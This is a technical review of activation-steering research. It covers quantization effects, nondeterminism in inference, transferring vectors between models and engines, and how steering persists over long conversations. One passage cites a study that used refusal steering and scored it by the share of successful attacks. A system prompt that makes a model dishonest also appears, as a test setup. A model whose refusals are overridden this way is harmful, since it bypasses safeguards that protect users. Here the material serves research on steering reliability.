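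They also had to replace their first accuracy test, the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Their method steers only the last token position at each step, and a multiple-choice answer takes one step, so MMLU scores stayed flat at every steering strength. When they steered all positions, the score fell from 0.80 to 0.36. A team that tests a compressed model only on single-step questions could miss the damage that steering does to longer answers.

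### Answer length and the point of collapse

The same team tried to steer how long the models reason, using pairs of verbose and terse answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, the median answer grew gradually from 203 tokens to 258 as the steering strength α rose from 0 to 40. At higher strengths, answers approached the 2,048-token limit and then broke down completely.

Steering did little to shorten the output. The largest reductions before failure were about 30% on Llama, 27% on Mistral, 15% on Qwen and 12% on Gemma. Slightly stronger steering made the models stop immediately and return nothing. The curves had the same shape at all three precisions, so quantization neither caused nor prevented this failure.

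The collapse also broke the matched-effect procedure, which sets its target at half the largest change from the unsteered result. When every answer failed, the software recorded a length of zero. For Qwen, zero is 203 tokens from the unsteered length, while the useful peak is only 55 away, so the procedure took the collapse as the largest effect and set a target of about 100 tokens. The strength that seemed to match this target lay between the last setting that produced answers and the first that produced none. The measured cost at matched strengths averaged 0.53 when many answers at nearby settings had failed, compared with 0.08 when almost none had.

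Excluding every strength at which more than 10% of answers failed made the targets sensible again. Lengthening answers on the 16-bit models then lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Qwen and 2.1 points for both Gemma and Llama. Llama lost 23.1 points at 8 bits, but that figure varied so much between draws that it could be due to chance. The team measured length on only about ten prompts per strength, and makes no firm claim about how much length steering reduces accuracy at any precision. An operator should still check Llama before assuming that 8-bit weights are harmless for every behaviour.

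### Applying a full-precision vector to a quantized model

Bhandari and Wade rebuilt the vector at every precision, but many operators would rather keep the vector they have already tested. In *One Vector or Many*, Makarov (2026) compared *transferred* vectors, which come from the full-precision model, with *refitted* vectors, which come from the quantized model's activations. He steered Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B away from toxic text at full precision and with 8-bit and 4-bit weights.

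Besides the ordinary difference of means, Makarov tested steering maps that shift different tokens differently. His best one groups the activations of toxic and non-toxic comments into 32 clusters each and pairs each toxic cluster with a non-toxic one, so that every toxic cluster has its own displacement towards non-toxic text. The map shifts a new token mainly by the displacements of the clusters nearest to it. It has many more parts that quantization could disturb than a single vector does.

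Steering still worked on the quantized models. At strength 3, the clustered map removed 88% to 92% of their toxicity, whether Makarov transferred the map or refitted it. For the 4-bit models, he compared transfer with refitting 24 times, covering four kinds of map, three strengths and both models. Transfer never left significantly more toxicity than refitting. The two did not differ significantly for the ordinary difference of means, the clustered map and one other. With the fourth kind, the refitted version was worse in four of six comparisons, but that map is unstable even at full precision, where changing the random seed of the clustering moved its average push by 12% to 29%.

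A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal, so the size of the uncertainty matters. Makarov's 95% intervals rule out transfer leaving over 14% more toxicity than the difference-of-means vector does. At strength 3, the difference-of-means vector leaves 15% to 24% of the original toxicity, so the upper limit on the extra toxicity is about 2% to 3% of the original, which is negligible for most purposes.

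The result may not extend to models that quantization changes more. When Makarov refitted the difference of means on the 4-bit models, it shifted by 11% to 13% of its length. Bhandari and Wade found cosine similarities as low as 0.945 for 4-bit Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to a shift of 33% if the vectors have equal length. Nobody has tested transfer on a model with a shift that large.

Makarov also tested only short answers, of at most 50 tokens, generated by always choosing the most likely token. The classifier that scored toxicity was trained on comments from the same source he used to build the maps, which could make the results look better than they are, although other classifiers broadly agreed with it on Granite. On harmless prompts, steering at strength 3 raised perplexity, a rough measure of how unnatural a text is, by 23% to 37%. A weaker setting would produce a smaller effect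 to preserve.

Before steering, the 4-bit version of Granite was 12% more toxic than the original. The 4-bit version of Gemma seemed to be 8% more toxic, though that increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An operator who compares only steered outputs before and after quantization could therefore mistake a change in the model for a change in the vector's effect. Both studies used only the bitsandbytes library for quantization, and neither tested methods that also quantize the activations, which might require rounding the steered state itself.

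### Why an identical request can produce different text

Some changes happen without any decision by the operator. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) explains that a prompt can produce one answer when the server processes it alone and another when the server processes it in a batch. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and identical requests should therefore produce identical text.

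The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If the software adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and it rounds back to 1 again after adding 0.0027. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same total.

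A language model computes sums of thousands of terms in its matrix multiplications, attention and normalisation. GPUs split a long sum into parts, compute the parts at the same time and combine the results. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the software chooses the split based on the input's size, which depends on how many requests share the batch. One user's sums can therefore differ slightly depending on how many other people are using the server.

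Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* made this explanation well known. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the lab argues that the main cause of nondeterminism is varying server load. An older explanation blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel GPU threads finish, but the lab argues that a normal pass through a language model rarely depends on that order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that the computation can be fully repeatable for a given batch but still depend on which batch a request lands in.

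Changing the hardware adds another source of variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that one GPU usually repeats its own results, but that software libraries select different routines for different GPU generations. The multiplication units also round intermediate results differently across generations.

Most of these tiny differences never change a word, but they can when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different words.

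Yuan and colleagues ran four models under twelve configurations, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They always chose the most likely next token. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, for one reasoning model and one ordinary chat model.

| Model and test | bfloat16 | 16-bit float | 32-bit float |
|---|---|---|---|
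| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so one changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, the variation is about one point. Longer reasoning is likely to contain more near-ties, and it leaves more text in which the resulting differences can grow. The length of the reasoning model's AIME answers varied by about 9,200 tokens per question in bfloat16, compared with 119 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A team measuring how much a vector shortens reasoning should therefore use many questions, or it may mistake the effect of rounding for an effect of steering.

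Steered and prompted requests are equally exposed to this because both pass through the same matrix multiplications. The steering step itself has no long sum to reorder, since it adds only one number to each coordinate of the hidden state. Either a steering vector or a prompt could make near-ties more or less common by changing the probabilities, but none of these papers compares the two.

### What deterministic software fixes

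Batch-invariant kernels are GPU routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. Thinking Machines Lab released a set of them, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, another serving engine, built on that work. The new routines replace the existing ones for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

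The deterministic version of vLLM is slower. In the lab's test, it produced a single unique answer, but a task took 42 seconds instead of 26, according to a summary posted on OpenAI's community forum and also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. An operator might accept that 62% increase when reconstructing a disputed answer but not for everyday traffic.

These kernels remove the effect of other users' requests on the output, but reproducing sampled tokens also requires a fixed seed. The kernels don't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU, and they don't correct the steering errors described earlier, such as an unsteered request reading a steered prefix cache.

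Yuan and colleagues propose keeping the weights at 16 bits but doing all the calculations at 32 bits. This makes rounding errors much smaller but doesn't fix the order of the sums, so a little variation remains in the last column of their results. If exact text isn't needed, they recommend sampling several times and reporting the average with error bars.

That is also the more useful test of whether a steering effect holds up. Besides his two runs on GSM8K, Vitenko tested VERS, his vector for shortening reasoning, twice on 400 other mathematics questions. It reduced token use by 32.2% and accuracy by 3.1 percentage points in one run, and by 30.2% and 2.1 percentage points in the other.

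### The same vector in two engines

Changing the serving engine may change both the order in which numbers are added and the code that applies the steering vector. A search found no study that applies the same vector to the same model in two engines and measures how its effect differs.

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* comes closest to a controlled comparison. Besides the problem with recomputed caches, it reports that vLLM's optimisations made long reasoning traces numerically unstable. The researchers dealt with this by running each experiment on several versions of the puzzles with different names for the same actions. They also chose a steering strength of 2/3 because its effect was steadier across these versions, although 4/5 gave a slightly larger average improvement. They didn't run the same steering in a second engine, so their results don't show how much of the variation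 came from vLLM.

According to the code repository for Ko and Chen's steering plug-in, a numerical comparison found that the plug-in reads the same hidden states as vLLM's own extraction tool. This is a useful check that the plug-in reads from the right place, but it involved only one engine and no steering.

A direct test would need to distinguish ordinary rounding from mistakes in the steering code. A team could give both engines the same prompts followed by the same fixed answers, so that the texts can't diverge, and record the log-probability of each answer token. The team would do this first without steering, to measure how much the engines already differ, and then with steering, to compare how far it shifts the log-probabilities in each engine. If steering shifts a token's log-probability by 2.00 in one engine and 1.98 in the other, rounding is a likely explanation. A shift of 4.00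 in the second engine would suggest that it adds the vector twice or uses a different scale. If the second engine applied the vector at the wrong layer, the difference would vary more from token to token.

### Reusing vectors in sibling models

Vectors can also transfer between models that have the same architecture but were trained differently. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) built a vector on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to reduce needless reflection. They then applied it, without rebuilding it, to two other 1.5-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and similar training data. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

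| Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the source | 60.8% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 81.2% |

The vector clearly helps in all three models, but the size of the gains depends on the test, because the software cut answers off at 4,096 tokens. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered source model solved only 18.2% of the problems, so many of its failures must be unfinished answers. Shorter reasoning lets more answers finish in time, and the gains might be much smaller with a generous limit. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't build new vectors on the two siblings, so we don't know how much better a native vector would have done.

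Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, made that comparison. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train one vector per layer, first in each model separately, and then swapped the vectors between related models. They express the result as a share of the gain that the receiving model gets from its own vectors:

share = (score with borrowed vectors − unsteered score) / (score with own vectors − unsteered score)

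If a model scores 20 unsteered, 40 with its own vectors and 31 with borrowed ones, the share is 11/20 = 0.55. A negative share means the borrowed vectors made the model worse.

| Vectors trained on → used in | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → chat model | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Chat model → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → mathematics model | 0.36 | 0.32 | none exists |
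| Mathematics model → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | none exists |
| Chat → mathematics model | 0.21 | 0.05 | none exists |
| Mathematics → chat model | 0.31 | −0.34 | none exists |

Only four of the fourteen transfers in the table kept more than half of the gain, the median transfer kept about a third, and one did harm. These results support a weaker claim than Sinii and colleagues' conclusion that further training largely preserves the relevant directions. Vectors from base models worked far better in chat models than chat-model vectors did in base models. An operator who fine-tunes a base model into a chat assistant has a fair chance of keeping some of the effect, but can't assume that vectors from one specialised model will work in another.

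In these experiments, Sinii and colleagues used vectors at every layer, optimised for a demanding task. They didn't test a single difference-of-means vector for a broad trait such as politeness, which might transfer better because it depends less on fine adjustments between layers.

### Mapping a vector into a larger model

A small model's vector needs converting before it fits a larger model's wider residual stream, usually with a linear map. Researchers run the same texts through both models and collect the hidden state of each token in each model. They then fit a matrix W and an offset b so that, as closely as possible,

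h_large ≈ W h_small + b

*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses such a map to transfer CAA vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family. Its formula adds the offset to the mapped vector. Vitenko leaves the offset out, which makes more sense for a vector that represents a difference. Subtracting two mapped states gives (W h₁ + b) − (W h₂ + b) = W(h₁ − h₂), so the offset cancels. Keeping it would add the same constant to every steering vector, whatever the behaviour.

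Vitenko mapped VERS from Qwen3-1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models and rescaled it to length 1. He steered each model at a layer about 70% of the way through the model. In VERS, α is already relative to the length of the hidden state. The middle columns cover 400 ordinary mathematics questions, and the last column covers 128 competition problems.

| Model | α | Tokens saved | Accuracy change, points | Accuracy change on hard problems |
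|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, the source | 1.00 | 30.2% | −2.1 | −7.0 |
| 8B | 0.75 | 31.9% | −0.1 | −3.2 |
| 30B | 0.75 | 30.2% | −0.6 | −5.4 |
| 235B | 1.50 | 35.1% | −0.8 | −5.6 |

The saving is very similar across models, partly because Vitenko tuned it to be. Using separate development questions, he chose for each model the acceptable strength whose saving was closest to the small model's. The experiment therefore shows that the direction transfers, but the strength had to be chosen again for each model. Even as a share of the state's length, the strength doesn't follow model size in any simple way. Raising α from 1.5 to 2 on the largest model made 39% of its answers to the competition problems hit the token limit.

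Random vectors sent through the same maps made answers longer in all three larger models, so the saving doesn't come from the mapping itself. On the 8B and 30B models, the mapped vector cut token use by 4 to 5 percentage points more than a difference-of-means vector built in the larger model. A mapped vector can therefore work better than one built in the target model if it was made with a better method.

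The ordinary questions were too easy to reveal much damage in the larger models, which solved 98% to 99% of them without steering. Steering lowered accuracy on the competition problems at every model size. All four models belong to one family and share a tokenizer, so their states are easy to match token by token. Comparing models with different tokenizers would first require a way to determine which states correspond.

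### Routine model updates

None of these experiments tests the change an operator is most likely to face, a new version of the same model after a modest amount of extra training. A search found no study that measures the effect of a vector already in use before and after such an update, with all settings held fixed. The swaps by Sinii and colleagues are the closest evidence, but turning a base model into a chat or mathematics model probably changes it far more than a small update would.

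Steering requires access to a model's internal states, so operators who steer a model usually also control its weights and can keep the old checkpoint running while they test the new one. They can run the same requests through the new model without steering, with the old vector, and with a vector rebuilt from the saved contrast pairs. If the old vector's gain over the unsteered model is the same in the new model as in the old one, they can keep it. If only the rebuilt vector works, the direction has changed. If neither vector works at the old strength, it is worth checking the length of the hidden state before concluding that the new model can't be steered.

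## Long answers and long conversations: tests over time

Most steering experiments score a single reply, but users may talk to a model for twenty turns, and the operator may want to switch steering on or off partway through. In the few longer tests, adding a vector at every token often made the text repetitive after several turns, while a vector added at only a few tokens kept its effect through long answers. With system prompts, the text stays fluent, but the requested behaviour becomes less frequent over time.

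### What remains after steering stops

Take again the operator who steers a first answer at the output of layer 13 and sets α to 0 for the second.

1. New tokens get no direct push, but they attend to the first answer's cache, which still holds steered keys and values from layer 14 upwards.
2. The new tokens' own states therefore shift slightly from layer 14 upwards, and so do the keys and values that the model computes from them.
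3. The words of the first answer influence every layer.

The cache can pass the shift only to higher layers, so the shift eventually reaches the top layer and can go no further. Text can keep carrying it, because each new word enters at the bottom layer and can influence the choice of the next. The steered states can therefore affect the rest of the conversation, but if a behaviour keeps growing from turn to turn, the text must also be contributing.

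The vector itself persists through many of those layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, in a Qwen and a Llama model. In all 14 cases, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network, at about block 18 or later. Most of the cached keys and values above the steering layer are therefore computed from states that still contain the vector in its original form.

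The stored values probably matter more than the stored keys. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) tested this with refusal steering and measured the share of successful attacks. Freezing the attention weights, which depend on the keys, at their unsteered levels reduced steering performance by about 9% on average. Removing the vector's influence on the values changed the result by at least 45%. Steering stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts after steering is switched off.

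To reproduce a later answer, an engineer therefore needs the transcript, the value of α for that turn and every earlier one, and a record of whether the software recomputed the cache between turns. An engineer who replays the second answer from the text alone, with α at 0, builds an unsteered cache and may get a different answer.

### How much the cache alone can change

A search found no experiment that switches steering off midway and then measures the steered behaviour turn by turn. In the closest experiment, from *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can report that someone has altered its internal states. They fixed the text of a first turn in advance and applied a vector for a concept, such as love or programming, while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct built the cache for that text. They then removed the vector and asked a question. The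 words were identical with and without steering, so any difference in the answer had to come from the cache.

| Question in the second turn | Change in the probability of "yes", in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Facts with a clear answer | less than 0.2 |
| Matters of opinion, such as pineapple on pizza | at most 8.0 |
| Facts that the model often gets wrong | up to 25.8 |
| Whether a concept had been injected, with no background | 0.1 |
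| The same, after a document on how models might detect this | 39.1 |

The leftover states had little effect on questions with a clear answer but a large effect on some where the model was less certain. The question's wording also mattered a lot. When the team asked instead whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the probability of "yes" rose by 36.2 points without any background document. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

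The model's intermediate layers also held information about which of nine concepts the team had used. Programming was identifiable 99.9% of the time under the best prompt, but cats and bread never were. This shows that a trace of the particular vector persists, but not that the model would start talking about programming.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered far more heavily than most operators would, at 22 layers and at every token of the first turn. Vitenko tested much lighter steering with VERS, his vector for shortening reasoning, which he adds at one layer and only at paragraph breaks. He ran each of 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens in total) through the model twice with the words held fixed, once with steering at the same places and once without.

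About 1% of the tokens came directly after a steered break, and steering changed their probabilities by a median factor of 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache. Their median probability ratio was 1.00, and 99.1% of them changed by less than 20%. Only 30 of the 1.9 million changed by more than a factor of ten.

The cached edits therefore had only a small effect on the later tokens. The remaining 0.9% is about 20 tokens in an average answer, and one different word can change the rest of a sampled answer. A rerun without the cached edits should behave nearly the same on average but may produce different text.

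A direct test of switching off would need four versions of each conversation. Researchers would generate one first answer with steering and one without, then build the cache for each text once with the vector and once without it. Counting how often the behaviour appears in each later turn would separate the influence of the words from that of the cache, and show how quickly each fades.

### Clearing the leftovers

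An operator who wants a clean switch-off has three main options.

| Remedy | What it removes | What stays | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the cache with α = 0 | Steered keys and values | The steered wording | Another pass over every token from the first steered one onwards |
| Steer fewer positions from the start | Most of the steered keys and values | A few edited positions and the wording | A new strength to choose, and possibly weaker control |
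| Start a new conversation | Both | Nothing | The user loses the history |

Recomputing the history without steering takes fairly little compute if the operator does it once. Twenty replies of 300 tokens make 6,000 tokens, which the model can process in parallel, as it would a long prompt. If the operator switches steering off after every reply and recomputes the whole history each time, the total rises to 300 + 600 + … + 6,000 = 63,000 tokens. Recomputing only the newest reply, as soon as it ends, keeps the total at 6,000, because the earlier replies have already been recomputed. If prefix caching is on, the software also has to avoid reloading the old steered blocks.

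The same trick could stop steered states from accumulating in the cache while steering stays on, though none of these studies tests this. Each reply would begin from an unsteered cache, so earlier turns would reinforce the vector's effect less, and the vector might need a higher strength.

The replay suggests that recomputing would change little for steering as sparse as VERS. Methods that act only on the prompt or the first few tokens also leave fewer edited positions. Starting a new conversation is the only remedy in the table that removes the wording, but a summary of the old conversation could bring some of it back.

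### Fifty paragraphs of one answer

VERS could also lose its effect over a long answer, or its edits could build up until the text broke down. In an earlier test with a closely related vector, Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break on 120 mathematics questions and grouped the paragraphs by their position in the answer. The table shows the share of paragraphs in each group that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait".

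| Paragraph | Unsteered | Steered | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6 to 10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11 to 15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16 to 20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21 to 30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31 to 50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The steering effect had not faded by the 50th paragraph. Repetition fell as the steered answers went on, and paragraphs stayed about the same length, so the text showed no sign of gradual collapse.

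Steering shortens the answers, so fewer steered answers reach the later rows, and those that do may be unusual. The count includes only doubts expressed in English. On competition problems, the small model switched to Chinese in 37% of its steered answers, and the count would miss any doubts it expressed in Chinese. The questions in this test were mostly easier, so such switching may be rarer here.

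### Twenty turns with the settings frozen

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a more demanding test on Qwen3-8B, using 20-turn conversations. The targets were five AxBench concepts, such as islands, mathematical operations and negative reviews of art. The follow-up questions were the same for every subject and made sense only given the earlier turns. Each method had 30 conversations, with replies of up to 300 tokens. The team chose each method's settings on the first turn and kept them for the rest of the conversation.

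The paper's own method, CCS, starts from the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average over all concepts. It then keeps only the directions along which the target varies more than the other concepts do. This is meant to remove accidental features, such as the subject of the example texts. To test this, the team built vectors from examples drawn about 90% from one group of topics. The unfiltered vector's AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, while the filtered vector scored 0.543.

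In the conversation test, a judge model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for concept and for fluency. The table gives the percentage of replies that scored at least 1, averaged separately over the first three turns and the last three. Linear-AcT is a method that rescales and shifts each coordinate of the hidden state.

| Method | Shows the concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 95 → 98 | 98 → 83 | 93 → 80 |
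| Linear-AcT | 66 → 59 | 83 → 76 | 52 → 37 |
| CAA | 51 → 50 | 65 → 13 | 36 → 10 |
| System prompt | 91 → 71 | 100 → 100 | 91 → 71 |
| Unsteered | 2 → 2 | 100 → 100 | 2 → 2 |

With CAA's vector, about half the replies still showed the concept at the end, but the text fell into repetition loops. Even early on, only 36% of replies were both fluent and on the concept, and a third were not fluent, so the strength chosen on the first turn left no margin for later turns. The software always chose the most likely token, with no penalty for repetition, which probably made the loops worse.

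The paper links the decline to the persistent cache, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cache's effect. The repetitive text also stayed in the context, and a model that has just repeated itself is likely to do so again. Recomputing the cache between turns with steering turned off would show how much of the decline the stored states cause.

CCS shows that the effect of a good fixed vector, applied at every token, can last for 20 turns, although fluency fell by 15 points here too. The vector's final 9-point lead over the system prompt is less certain. Each figure comes from 90 replies, so the standard error of the difference would be over 6 points even if the replies were independent. Replies within a conversation are related, so the true uncertainty is larger.

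### Prompt drift and reminders

The system prompt's drop from 91% to 71% is an example of prompt drift, the gradual weakening of an instruction as a conversation grows. The instruction to focus on incorporating the concept throughout the responses appeared only once, before the first turn. By the twentieth turn, the model's attention was also spread over thousands of tokens of other text. The replies stayed fluent, so checking only text quality would not have revealed the drift.

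Comparing this prompt with steering somewhat favors steering, because the software reapplied the vector at every token. A closer match would be an instruction restated in every turn. A 20-token reminder before each of 20 replies adds 400 tokens, about 7% of the length of the replies, and takes up 50 MB of cache on Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment didn't include such a reminder, so it can't show whether steering lasts longer than a repeated prompt.

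*DIAL* (2026) describes a method that falls between the two. The operator gives a small trained network a written instruction and a level of adherence, and the network edits the hidden state at one layer. At every token, the network attends to the stored instruction and the 16 most recent edited states, so the instruction does not become more distant as the conversation grows, unlike one that appears only in the system prompt. The edits also depend on the current hidden state, so they could become less accurate in conversations much longer than the training examples. DIAL processes every prompt and generated token, so switching it off mid-conversation can leave edited states throughout the cache.

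### Steering only the tokens that need it

DIAL does not steer a token if its state already meets the target. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) tested two simpler rules of this kind against steering at a fixed strength. A system prompt told Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to be dishonest or dismissive, and the steering was meant to restore honesty or compassion.

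Unlike fixed-strength steering, *steer-to-target* and *steer-to-mirror* use the projection of a token's state onto the steering direction, which measures how far along that direction the state already is. A classifier supplies the boundary between honest and dishonest states, and both rules change only tokens below it. Steer-to-target moves each of these tokens to a chosen value on the honest side. Steer-to-mirror reflects each one across the boundary, so tokens further below it move further.

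In a made-up example, the boundary is 0, the target is 4, and the fixed method adds 4 to everything.

| Projection before steering | Fixed strength | Steer-to-target | Steer-to-mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| −0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

The third token needed no help, but the fixed method pushed it to 9, possibly well beyond the values the model normally produces.

In single answers to the dishonesty test, all three methods raised honesty to about 62 to 77 out of 100, with coherence at about 87 to 89, which hardly distinguished them. The team then used the same settings in 20 five-turn conversations for honesty and 40 ten-turn conversations for compassion, with an unsteered copy of the model as the user. To measure repetition, they counted sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and four-word sequences that had already appeared.

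Fixed-strength steering produced a lot of repetition within and between replies. Steer-to-target and steer-to-mirror produced substantially less and still maintained the trait. Both kinds of repetition tend to increase as any conversation gets longer, so Herbster and colleagues also reported unsteered conversations for comparison.

The two rules probably help partly because they add less steering, or none, once honest earlier replies have moved new tokens towards the honest side. Fewer edits also leave fewer steered states in the cache. However, the rules can't correct for everything in the cache, because they measure the state at the steering layer, while the steered keys and values act only in the layers above it.

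### How often, how strongly and where

Vitenko cites a finding contrary to his own. By his account, *Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that editing the state at every token made the output incoherent after a few turns. That agrees with the results for CAA and for fixed-strength steering on Llama-3.3-70B, and the differences between the methods may explain why VERS did not have this problem.

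| Method | Steered tokens | Size of each push | Result over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA, in the 20-turn test | Every generated token | Up to the full length of the state | Fluent replies fell from 65% to 13% |
| CCS, in the same test | Every generated token | Up to the full length of the state | Fluent replies fell from 98% to 83% |
| Steer-to-target and steer-to-mirror | Those below the boundary | Depends on the token | Much less repetition than at fixed strength |
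| VERS | Paragraph breaks, about 1% to 5% of tokens | The full length of the state | Steady to the 50th paragraph |

How often each method steers explains the difference better than how strongly it steers each token, because VERS pushes as hard as the strongest setting allowed for CAA. In a 300-token reply, CAA steers all 300 tokens, while VERS steers only about 3 to 15, and the model can compute the tokens in between almost normally.

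Choosing the steered tokens at random also helps. In experiments reported in *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), the software decided independently at each token whether to steer. Steering only a fraction of the tokens kept most of the effect on toxicity and emotion and damaged fluency less. The best strength rose as the fraction fell, so an operator who steers less often has to retune the strength.

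The position of the steered tokens also matters. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists the highest strengths tested for difference-of-means vectors. For Gemma, these were 3 when steering all tokens, 5 for all prompt tokens and 50 for all generated tokens. For Llama, they were 3, 5 and 80. These limits are not exact breaking points, but they suggest that steering disrupts a model at much lower strengths when applied to prompt tokens than when applied to generated tokens.

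This could help explain why conversations break down when single answers don't. A steered answer becomes part of the prompt for the next turn. If the answer's keys and values stay in the cache, the next reply starts from a context steered at a strength that may be ten times too high for a prompt. None of these studies tests that explanation, but recomputing the cache between turns would.

The comparison with VERS is also imperfect. Vitenko tested single answers to mathematics questions, and the 789 answers in his replay averaged about 2,400 tokens, while 20 replies can total 6,000 tokens. VERS also discourages one kind of paragraph, whereas the AxBench vectors have to bring an unrelated subject into every reply.

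An operator who expects long conversations should therefore test steering strengths on late turns as well as the first before choosing one. In the 20-turn test, this might have led to a lower strength for CAA and more readable replies, though fewer replies would have shown the concept.
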